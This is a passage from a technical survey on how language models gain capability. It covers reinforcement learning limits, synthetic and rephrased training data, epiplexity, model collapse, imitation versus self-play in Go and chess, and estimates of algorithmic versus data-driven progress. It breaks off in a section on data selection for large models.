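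Ordinary reinforcement learning might be limited to problems the original model can sometimes solve, because there is no success to reinforce when every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that overcoming this limit requires outside structure, such as an ordered series of problems.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build new abilities by improving steps a model can already do. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It would solve the problem about once in 100 billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 90%, the model would succeed about once in 200 attempts. None of the steps is new, but the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, and further training has successes to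 reinforce.

So the difference between drawing out an existing ability and adding a new one is partly a matter of degree. For short problems, the evidence favours drawing out, which explains why a handful of prompts can be enough. The evidence is much less informative about long tasks, where small gains in reliability multiply, or about heavier training of larger models, because the teams led by Wang, Mao and Zhang all used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

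## Can a network make useful training data out of the data it has?

Even without a checker to score the results, training language models on text that a model has rewritten or made up often improves them. A basic theorem of information theory seems to rule that out. Let W be whatever the developer wants to learn about, X the dataset, and Y anything computed from the dataset. The data-processing inequality is

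$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W)$$

where I(X;W), the mutual information, measures how much X reduces uncertainty about W. Random choices during the computation don't help, because they have nothing to do with W. In the taxi example, W is the true airport surcharge and X is the list of fares. The average of the ten airport fares is typically 63 cents off, and no way of rewriting those fares can reveal by how much.

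But the theorem limits what is present in the data, and a particular learner can get much less out of it than that. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, point to a known weakness of language models, which is that they don't learn "B is A" from training on "A is B". If a corpus contains only the sentence "The head of the Tallinn office is Maria Kask", the model may be unable to say what Maria Kask does. The reversed sentence adds nothing for a reader who can reverse it themselves, but the network learns something from it. This is an optimisation gain because no example comes from outside the corpus.

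### Information for a limited learner

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the distinction precise. They consider every program P that gives a probability to each possible dataset and runs within T steps. Recording the data X with the program's help takes |P| bits for the program itself, plus log₂ 1/P(X) bits for whatever the program fails to predict. P* is the program with the smallest expected total:

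$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

$$S_T(X)=|P^*|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

Epiplexity, S_T, is the amount of structure that a learner can extract with computing time T. Time-bounded entropy, H_T, is the amount of information that still looks random to that learner. A series of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it as well as any longer one. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

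Under these definitions, computation can create information. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. The string contains no more information than the seed for an observer with unlimited time, but nearly every bit is unpredictable to an observer limited to fast algorithms. This randomness is useless for training, but some other computations create structure as well as randomness.

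Finzi and colleagues demonstrate this with cellular automata. Each one starts from a row of 64 cells, each set to 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new value that depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The team trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from a random starting row, using three different rules:

| Rule | New value of a cell | Training loss | Entropy | Epiplexity |
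|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Settles quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Makes no progress | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Any of these rules can be stated in eight bits, so an observer with unlimited computing power who knows the rule and the starting rows learns nothing from the results. Rule 15 moves the row 48 places to the right, which is easy to learn. Rule 30 scrambles the cells too thoroughly for the models to predict anything. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide. A model that cannot work through all 48 steps can still learn how these patterns behave, although they are not part of the rule itself.

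How much there is to learn therefore depends on the learner. In a related experiment with rule 54, the team also let models compute the intermediate rows. Above a certain amount of computation, this approach suddenly became better, probably because the models had learned the exact rule. The measured epiplexity then fell abruptly.

The simplest way to estimate epiplexity uses the loss curve of a training run. If Z_i is the i-th training example and P_i the model just before it trains on that example, the estimate is

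$$\sum_{i}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)}\right)$$

which is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss over a billion tokens averages 0.2 bits per token above its final value, for example, the model has absorbed about 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. A more rigorous method typically gives values several times smaller, though the two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more. Using the rigorous method, Finzi and colleagues found the most epiplexity in web text, less in chess games and the least in small images, where over 99% of the information looked random.

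Their chess experiment comes closest to testing whether a network can learn more from a fixed dataset. They trained models on the same games written in two ways, with the final board position either after the moves or before them, so neither version contained more information about the games. Working out the board from the moves is simple, while predicting the moves from the final board is harder and forces the model to learn more about positions. The harder order had a higher loss and more epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on it did as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

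Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on a given task, because the structure it measures may be irrelevant to that task. They also calculate that, for data that follows a scaling law of the Chinchilla form, the epiplexity of a dataset with 𝒟 tokens approaches a limit proportional to 𝒟^(1−β) as compute grows. With the corrected Chinchilla value of β, ten times as much text multiplies that limit by about 4.3.

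### Rephrasing by an outside model

The most common way to generate training text is to have a language model rephrase existing documents. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) used an off-the-shelf model to rewrite web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. At the same pretraining compute, adding the rewritten pages improved perplexity by more than 10% on average and accuracy on 13 question-answering tasks by more than 2%. The team attributes these gains partly to better writing and to styles that resemble the tests. Some of the improvement may also come from the rephrasing model's knowledge, since it had learned from a lot of other text.

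*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same Stanford team as *Pre-training under infinite compute*, reports a stricter comparison that uses the same amount of text and a well-tuned repetition baseline. The team trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. Repetition with tuned weight decay gave a held-out loss of 3.55. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote 32 Wikipedia-style versions of each document, and adding these lowered the loss to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text. The held-out text was ordinary web text, so the synthetic versions' resemblance to it can't explain the gain.

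Joining all the versions of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, raised the factor further, to 1.64. Inserting explanations into each document of how one part leads to the next raised it to 1.80. The real text still needed repeating, since the best runs with 32 versions went through it 16 or 32 times. In a smaller test, about 70% of the improvement depended on keeping the real text in the mix.

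Kim and colleagues argue that their models weren't just absorbing Llama's knowledge. Models with 1.5 billion parameters gained more from the generated text than smaller ones did, whereas a stronger model should have less to learn from the same teacher. This is suggestive, but even the larger models had trained on only 200 million tokens of real text, far fewer than Llama, so they could still have had much to learn from it.

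Kim and colleagues also found that extra text written by a model of the same size, trained on the same corpus, did not improve the loss that an ensemble approaches as it grows (3.32 instead of 3.31). Text from Llama lowered that limit by at least 0.12. They conclude that rephrasing has an effect that distillation from an equivalent model does not. But knowledge that Llama learned from data outside the corpus would produce the same pattern.

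Rephrasing may also lose its advantage as models grow. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, compared it with repetition in models of 14 to 600 million parameters. In their law, D unique tokens and D′ repeated or paraphrased ones count as D + ηD′ fresh tokens. As D′ grows, the extra effective data approaches R* times the original dataset, where

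$$R^*=K\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{\rho}N^{\sigma}$$

and K, ρ and σ have separate fitted values for repetition and paraphrasing. For a model with 30 million parameters and 20 unique tokens per parameter, the constants imply that paraphrases can add up to about 35 times the original data, and repetition about 14 times. At 600 million parameters, the figures are about 0.7 for paraphrases and 4 for repetition.

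This seems to contradict the finding that larger models gain more from rephrasing. However, Qin and colleagues used a much weaker rephrasing model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and made only one pass over the combined text, so each added paraphrase reduced the share of real text. Kim's team had tuned that share. Data was also far scarcer for Kim's models, which had less than one token per parameter, than in Qin's comparison at 20 tokens per parameter. Each result could hold in its own setting, and neither team counted the compute used to write the new text.

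*RePro* (2025) does count the computation used for rephrasing. For comparison, a model with 1 billion parameters was trained for four passes on the best 28.8 billion tokens from a pool of 72 billion, which used as much computation as rephrasing and training together. The model trained with rephrased text still did better in all five categories of tasks. So rephrasing can be worth the extra computation, at least when much of the original text is of low quality. However, the experiment doesn't test the fixed-dataset claim, because the rephrasing model was not restricted to the same pool.

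### Learning from a few documents

Generated text has had some of its largest effects when a pretrained model has to learn the contents of a small collection of documents. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) turned articles totalling about 1.3 million tokens into 455 million tokens of new text about the people, places and things in them, then trained Llama 3 8B on the new text. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a thesis on such methods, this gave 80% of the improvement from letting the model consult the articles while it answered questions. As the amount of generated text grew, simply rephrasing the articles did much less well than this method. But a stronger outside model, rather than Llama 3 8B, wrote the new text.

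In *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B rephrase the same articles without a stronger teacher, then trained it on its own versions. After 840 million training tokens, its accuracy on questions about the articles had risen by 16.6 points. Repeating the original articles for as many tokens, about 650 passes, added at most 3.5 points. The method did little for anatomy, where training on a rephrased textbook added 3.0 points and repeating the original added 1.5, while looking up passages in the book added 12.6. One possible reason is that the anatomy questions weren't drawn from the textbook, whereas the article questions came directly from the articles.

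Whether this counts as a fixed dataset depends on what the dataset includes. Llama had knowledge and writing skills from pretraining that were not in the articles. But if the dataset includes everything Llama had already learned from, the team added almost nothing new, only some general instruction data to prevent forgetting. On that view, the model learned much more from its data by rewriting the articles and training on the results than by training repeatedly on the originals.

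### A generator trained on the same corpus

The thesis is stricter and requires the generator to learn from the same pretraining corpus as the final model. Yang and colleagues tested this with 3-billion-parameter models. They collected pairs of related documents from the corpus, then took a model pretrained on that corpus and trained it to write one document of a pair when given the other. They then had it write new documents from real ones. For example, it wrote an essay about espresso machines and beans from a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego.

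Ordinary pretraining treats documents as separate, so the model has no direct reason to learn how they are related. Yang and colleagues describe the relation through a shared concept c:

$$P(d_2\mid d_1)=\int P(d_2\mid c)\,P(c\mid d_1)\,dc$$

To write d₂ well, the generator has to infer from d₁ what the two documents have in common. The final model then learns some of what the generator has learned by training on the new text.

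The comparison kept the number of training tokens equal. One model repeated the real text 20 times, another replaced some of the repetition with generated text, and a third had much more fresh text:

| | 10 billion unique tokens, 200 billion processed | 50 billion unique tokens, 1 trillion processed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with repetition only | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Gain from generated text | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
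| Gain from fresh text | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Perplexity on web text with repetition only | 5.74 | 4.51 |
| Reduction from generated text | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Reduction from fresh text | 1.02 | 0.12 |

In average accuracy on six sets of questions, generated text provided 42% of the benefit of fresh text in the smaller experiment and nearly half in the larger one. In perplexity, its share fell from about half to about a sixth. (The larger experiment had only 482 billion fresh tokens available, so even the third model repeated its text about twice.)

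This is the best evidence that a network can make useful training data from its own corpus, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Yang and colleagues did not count the compute used to train the generator and write the text, which probably brings the whole procedure to about twice the compute of the repetition run. That run had levelled off, so more passes would not have helped much, but the team used the same training settings throughout, and stronger regularisation or an ensemble might have improved the baseline. The team also used a separate embedding model from the Qwen family to identify related documents, which introduced a small amount of outside information.

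An automated check also found factual errors in 15.1% of the generated documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. Training on generated text can evidently help even when some of it is false.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two networks without a corpus. One writes short computer programs, and the other learns to predict their output. The first is rewarded when the output is still hard for the second to predict but builds on what the second has recently learned. The second network's loss on real text, images, speech and music fell as a power law in training compute, although neither network had trained on any such data. Improvement was much slower when the programs were drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

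The gains fit the idea of epiplexity, since short programs can produce output with a lot of structure. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that the network learns general patterns such as copying and recursion, which occur in many kinds of data. It can't learn particular facts about the world this way. Training did use some information about real data, because the team chose the learning rates and a few other settings by the loss on web text and DNA.

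Training a language model on text it generated without a prompt is less effective. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) found that the gains were temporary and depended on the model. In one set of results, scores on school and competition mathematics didn't improve, programming scores fell substantially, and training on an equal amount of ordinary text often worked as well or better on the remaining tests.

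### Model collapse

Training on generated text can also make a model steadily worse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines model collapse as the gradual decline of generative models trained repeatedly on their own output, and attributes it mainly to a growing loss of information about the real data.

Rare examples disappear first. Suppose one type of fare appears once in 1,000 journeys. If a model learns the frequencies perfectly and generates 1,000 new journeys, the chance that none of them includes this fare is 37%. A model trained only on those journeys can't recover it. After ten rounds of training and generation, the chance that the fare has disappeared is about 84%.

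Real models show the same tendency. Herel and Mikolov found in *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* (2024) that GPT-2 produced repetitive text after long training on its own output. *Break Step* (2026) describes self-training loops with public models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, the model continues 4,200 short prompts from Wikipedia, a filter keeps 2,100 of the results, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on them. Although only text passes from one round to the next, the vocabulary becomes less varied, faster in some models than in others.

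Any further training changes a model, so a test of model collapse needs a control. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proposes training a second copy of the model on the same number of tokens of fresh real text in every round. A developer with a fixed corpus has no fresh text to add, so a control that repeats the original text would be more informative for them.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurred when generated data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. The taxi example shows how errors build up when the real data is replaced. A model estimates the airport surcharge from ten real fares and is typically off by 63 cents. It then generates ten fares around that estimate, with the usual random variation of 2 euros. If the next model learns only from these, it adds an independent error of the same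 size. If this process repeats, the tenth model is typically off by 2 euros and the hundredth by 6.30 euros.

If each model instead averages all the fares so far, real and generated, the t-th batch counts for only 1/t of the estimate. The typical error then stays below

$$0.63\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots}=0.63\sqrt{\frac{\pi^2}{6}}\approx 0.81\text{ euros}$$

however many rounds there are. The estimate no longer drifts away, but it is still worse than the first model's.

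Researchers disagree about whether mixing real and generated data prevents model collapse, and differing definitions of collapse may explain part of the disagreement. Keeping the original data can be enough to prevent collapse if the term means that errors grow without limit, but mixing may not be enough if it means doing worse than a model trained on clean data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result in which collapse persists despite mixing, and suggests that each round of training may need fresh real data. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) also notes that stability depends on the share of real data in each round.

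The successful methods avoid most of these conditions. They generate text once, usually start each new text from a real document, and keep the real documents in the training mix. It is less clear whether repeating the process, with each improved model as the next generator, would help further. Kotha and colleagues found that raising the generator's size from 3 to 8 billion parameters added 3.8 points to the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter student, but going from 8 to 70 billion added only 1.2. A generator that had already trained on the articles was no better than the original one. So most of the benefit of simple rephrasing probably comes in the first round.

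## Can a network outperform the people whose work it learned from?

Most training data records what people wrote or did, so a network that imitated it perfectly might do no better than they did. The board game Go is a good test case because playing strength is easy to measure. Before 2014, no program could match the best professionals. A few years later AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), far surpassed them after learning only from games against itself. Could a network reach that strength by training endlessly on human games from before 2014?

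The argument against this is that training rewards the network for predicting human moves. If most players would make a mistake in a position, the network lowers its loss by predicting that mistake. More passes over the games bring it closer to typical human play and eventually cause overfitting, but they never reward it for finding a better move than the players did.

A network trained on the games of thousands of players might outperform them all because it learns something from each. One player may be excellent at endgames and another at fights in the corner, and a little tuning might get the network to use both skills in one game. On this view, the obstacle is the small number of human games, and enough new games at the same level, followed by a little tuning, would produce superhuman play.

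### Human games and self-play

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, provides a fairly direct comparison. Its network takes a board position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. During training, the network guides a search through 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually finds a stronger move than the network's first choice. The network then trains to match the search's choices and predict the winner, and the improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

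Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), ran this procedure for three days from random play, which produced 4.9 million games. They also trained a network of the same design on amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. They then tested the networks on professional games:

| Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner | Playing strength |
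|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 54.3% | 0.207 | Lost to the self-play program before the latter had trained for a day |
| Self-play for three days | 49.0% | 0.177 | Won 100–0 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol |
| Self-play for 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 | Elo rating of 5,185 |

(On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The program that beat Lee Sedol had 3,739. Silver and colleagues plot the human-trained player's rating without stating it.)

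The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves and much worse at winning. It was also worse at predicting who would win professional games, although the self-play network had never trained on a human game. Always giving even odds would produce an error of 0.25, so neither network predicted winners very well. (Part of the human-trained network's deficit comes from the switch to professionals, since its error on new amateur games was 0.185.)

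More human games would probably have improved move prediction by less than two percentage points. The network matched 62.0% of the moves in its training games and 60.4% in new amateur games, and a network of that size trained on unlimited games of the same kind would probably have scored between those figures. Having too few games was more of a problem for predicting winners, and so for judging positions, because each game contains many moves but only one result. Silver and colleagues had to cut the weight on predicting winners to 1% of its usual value to avoid overfitting.

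### How imitation can beat every player it copies

A network can still outperform its sources without any self-play, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed for chess. Their explanation depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. If the model has learned the probability p(y) for move y, then at temperature τ it plays that move with probability

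$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it learned for that move, while at a temperature near zero it almost always plays the most probable one.

Suppose three players each face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one. Every player then finds the good move 67% of the time. A network that fits their games perfectly gives the good move a probability of two-thirds in every position, so at a temperature of 1 it does exactly as well as they do. A lower temperature works like a majority vote:

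| Players who find the good move in a position | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 67% | 80% | 99.9% |
| One of three, with the others making the same mistake | 33% | 20% | 0.1% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The top row applies to all three positions in the example, so at a low temperature the network plays them almost perfectly, although none of the players does. If two players make the same mistake in a position, lowering the temperature makes the network play that position worse than the three players do on average. If all three make the mistake, changing the temperature doesn't help.

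Zhang and colleagues proved that when all the players contribute equally in every position, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. They also proved that an imitator trained on even a single player can beat that player at a low temperature if the player's mistakes are random, because the good move is then still the most common one.

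To test whether a network can outperform the players it learned from, researchers trained networks with 50 million parameters on the moves of online chess games between players rated up to a set maximum. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At that temperature, the network trained on players rated up to 1000 chose the same move as Stockfish, a strong chess program, in 29.6% of positions, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. Most of the benefit of the lower temperature came from a small number of positions, where it presumably avoided serious blunders.

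A network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. They found that moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits, in positions common enough to compare. A player rated 1000 may resemble one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000.

That explanation is plausible, but three datasets are weak evidence for it. Networks of this size have to work out the board from a list of moves, and perhaps they can't play much above 1500 whatever their data. That would explain why two networks with different training limits ended up at about the same rating.

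### Shared mistakes

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) discusses three voters with equal error rates and independent errors. If each is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If each is still wrong 20% of the time but every mistake is shared by exactly two voters, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, more often than any single voter.

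Adding voters helps little when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that N attempts are worth when their errors have an average correlation ρ:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 votes, and even an unlimited number count as only 3.3.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 language models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A network trained on a crowd's answers would have the same problem with misconceptions that the crowd shares.

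### Combining what different people know

A network trained on human games could reach superhuman play partly by averaging away the players' mistakes. The larger claim is that it can also combine the skills of different players. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of this idea in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) by training language models on texts by simulated experts about fictional people and places.

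In one experiment, each expert was correct on only 20% of the facts, but a model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. About 20 experts give the right answer to each question, while the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones, so the right answer is the most common even without a majority.

In another, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model answered almost everything correctly. This works even when the non-experts share the same misconceptions, as long as they rarely write about subjects they don't understand, which is only partly true of real text.

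The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask for the mayor of a person's birthplace when one expert knows where the person was born and another knows who is mayor of that town. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names occur together. When it wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%. More training examples of combined facts also helped, although each example used only one expert's knowledge.

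Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills, and such discovery matters a great deal in Go. AlphaGo Zero first rediscovered standard human corner sequences, then came to play variations that professionals had not known more often than the standard ones. A network can't produce such a variation by taking a vote among players who never play it.

There is also little evidence that tuning can take a network beyond the level of its data. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a Go network that can imitate players of a chosen rank or professionals of a chosen year, so one network can switch between several levels of play. In *CHSM8* (2026), tuning a chess network on one top player's games improved its accuracy at predicting that player's moves by at most 3.2 percentage points. Neither result shows a network playing better than everyone it learned from.

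### The same positions with better labels

Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero both new positions and better moves to learn from, so we can't tell from its success which mattered more. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) kept the positions from 10 million human chess games but discarded the players' moves. They used the chess engine Stockfish to score every legal move in each position, producing 15.3 billion scores that would have taken about 24 years to compute in a single process.

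A network with 270 million parameters trained on these scores for 2.67 passes through the data. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people without searching ahead. Positions from ordinary human games were evidently good enough to learn from when they had much better labels.

The network still didn't match its teacher. In a tournament between programs it had a rating of 2299, while Stockfish had 2711 with the same thinking time that it had used for the labels. (The 600-point gap between the network's own two ratings is a warning against comparing ratings from different groups of opponents. It also makes the exact size of the gains reported by Zhang and colleagues uncertain.)

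Ruoss and colleagues then compared three kinds of label, using smaller networks. The ratings are relative to a network that learned only Stockfish's best move:

| Label | From the same 1 million games | With the same number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best move only | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the position | +257 | +264 |
| Score of every legal move | +492 | +252 |

Training on position scores instead of best moves added 257 points, with almost no change in the number of labels. Scoring every legal move in the same games, rather than scoring each position once, produced about 29 times as many labels and added another 235 points. Changing the kind of label therefore helped about as much as increasing the number of labels 29-fold.

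One reason is that a score carries more information than the name of the best move, which doesn't show how much worse the alternatives are. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on how strongly Stockfish favours each move would close most of the gap. The comparison also favours scores because a network trained on them evaluates the result of every legal move before playing, while the other network makes a single prediction.

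More accurate labels made no clear difference to these small networks. When Stockfish had ten times as long to score each move, the share of chess puzzles solved went from 84.0% to 83.3%. With labels this accurate, performance was probably limited by the networks' ability to learn from them.

### Which ceiling applies?

The first limit on a network that predicts human moves comes from its training objective, which holds it to the average play of the people in the data. If the network is trained on scores instead, the limit is near the strength of whoever or whatever assigned them. Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to significantly outperform its teacher. Repeating the training endlessly doesn't raise either limit, because it only brings the network closer to the same target.

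People can improve a trained model's performance further by changing how they use it. Lowering the temperature takes no extra computation, but it helps only where the good move is already the most probable. Search can also find good moves that the network ranks low. The larger AlphaGo Zero network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice and 5,185 with search, so searching during the game added more than 2,000 points.

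Search works well in Go because a program can play out any continuation and use the rules to determine the winner. Language models have a similar way to check answers when they can run programs. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took 16 answers from a model to each of 150 competition mathematics questions. When the most common answer was wrong, the right one was often missing from all 16, so no method of voting could have found it. Having the same model reason further rarely changed the answer, while running programs corrected more answers than it made wrong.

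The data limits a network to what a practical learner can work out from the records. A learner with unlimited computing power wouldn't need any games of Go, because the rules already determine the best move in every position. Human records are least useful where everyone makes the same mistake or nobody has tried the better move. A learner can get past this limit by trying new moves and checking the results, but this adds new data. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025), a program that combined imitation with exploration scored about 11,500 points in a video game where its demonstrator had scored about 1,900.

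A program that starts from human games can still become superhuman. AlphaGo Master learned from human games before it trained by self-play, and it reached an Elo rating of 4,858. It lost by 89 games to 11 to AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. But Master also used hand-designed inputs, so the human games may not explain the loss.

A network trained endlessly on Go games from before 2014 would probably outplay most of the people in the records if its moves were sampled at a low temperature, and adding search would make it stronger. There is no evidence to suggest that repeated training on those games alone would make it as strong as AlphaZero. Self-play could plausibly close much of the remaining gap, but the network would then be learning from millions of games that no human had played.

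## How much past progress came from better data and how much from better training?

Developers can now match the language models of a few years ago with far less computation. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress and measure it as the fall in the training compute needed for a given result. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the operations, it has a compute multiplier, or compute-equivalent gain, of 2. Despite the name, the measure includes gains from better data as well as better methods, because newer models usually also train on better-chosen text.

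Here, better data means better selection and quality, and better training means improvements to the model and its recipe, such as its architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. Neither includes using more examples or training for more steps. Separating optimisation gains from data gains is a different question, which involves comparing repeated text with fresh text of the same kind.

### How researchers estimate the rate

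Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with perplexities measured on Wikipedia articles or on an older collection, the Penn Treebank. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which every parameter and every token becomes worth more each year:

$$L=\frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}},\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=N\,e^{a(Y-Y_0)},\qquad D_{\text{eff}}=D\,e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

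Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The best estimate was that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The requirement therefore falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

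The fit doesn't determine a and b separately, because a higher value of one goes with a lower value of the other. Even a precise value of b wouldn't show whether a token is worth more because the text is better or because the method learns more from it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish the two.

One of their examples shows how large the effect of the text can be. When another team added Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training mix of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, keeping the amount of text the same, perplexity on Wikipedia articles fell from 8.27 to 5.59. A year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by only about 10%, so by this measure the new mix was worth nearly four years. (Ho and colleagues expect the effect on their overall estimate to be minor, because it should matter for only a few models, such as GPT-2.)

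This ambiguity can lead to double counting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithms and data as three separate drivers of progress, and takes its figure for algorithmic progress, 2- to 6-fold a year, from a 2024 study. If that figure already includes gains from better text, the report counts data quality twice, under both algorithms and data.

Other estimates are higher and even less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used capability scores that combine many benchmarks. According to a table that Ho compiled for Epoch AI, a research group, its main method gave a factor of about 6 a year, and two alternatives gave 10 and 20. Ho's own guess is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, including gains from reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. Ho also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that such fits assume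 all laboratories have equally good methods and data at any one time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the effect of one can be counted as the effect of the other.

### Old methods on new data

A more direct test is to train old recipes on new datasets and new recipes on old ones. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published such an experiment. The team chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models from scratch using combinations of the two, with compute budgets of up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger web collection with far more sophisticated filtering. The team scored the models on OLMES, ten fairly easy tests that are mostly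 multiple choice.

| Change between 2019 and 2025 | Compute multiplier | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better dataset | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

(The figure of 15 follows from the joint yearly rate over six years.)

So a model trained on the newest dataset could reach the old score with a twelfth of the compute. Dataset size can't explain much of this gain. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the oldest dataset, has about 9 billion tokens, enough for that run without repeating any data.

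The team also trained each of the 49 combinations once, at about a third of the largest budget. The sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variance in scores, which suggests that better recipes don't depend much on particular datasets. But multiplying the separate compute multipliers clearly doesn't give the joint gain, since 12.0 times 3.7 is 44, about three times too high. One possible reason is that a model with both improvements reaches the old score on a very small budget, where each improvement may help less.

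Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found the same when they combined changes of method. A modern small model was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, whereas multiplying the gains from the separate changes gave a figure of 21.7 times. Any exact split of past progress between data and method is therefore partly a matter of convention.

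The figure for recipes also leaves out much of what model research has achieved. Many improvements keep very large runs stable or reduce the computation needed for long texts, which hardly matters for a small model. All the runs used the same tokeniser and text length, and the learning rate was the main setting that the team tuned. Most of the data collections are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The experiment didn't test text from new sources, solutions written by experts or text generated by models. The gains from better selection within a fixed archive must eventually reach a limit.

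### Does better selection still help large models?

The largest training runs now probably exceed 10²⁶ operations, ten million times the biggest budget in the experiment. A small model has little capacity and sees little text, so it gains a lot from skipping bad pages, but a large run can run out of good pages and have to repeat them.

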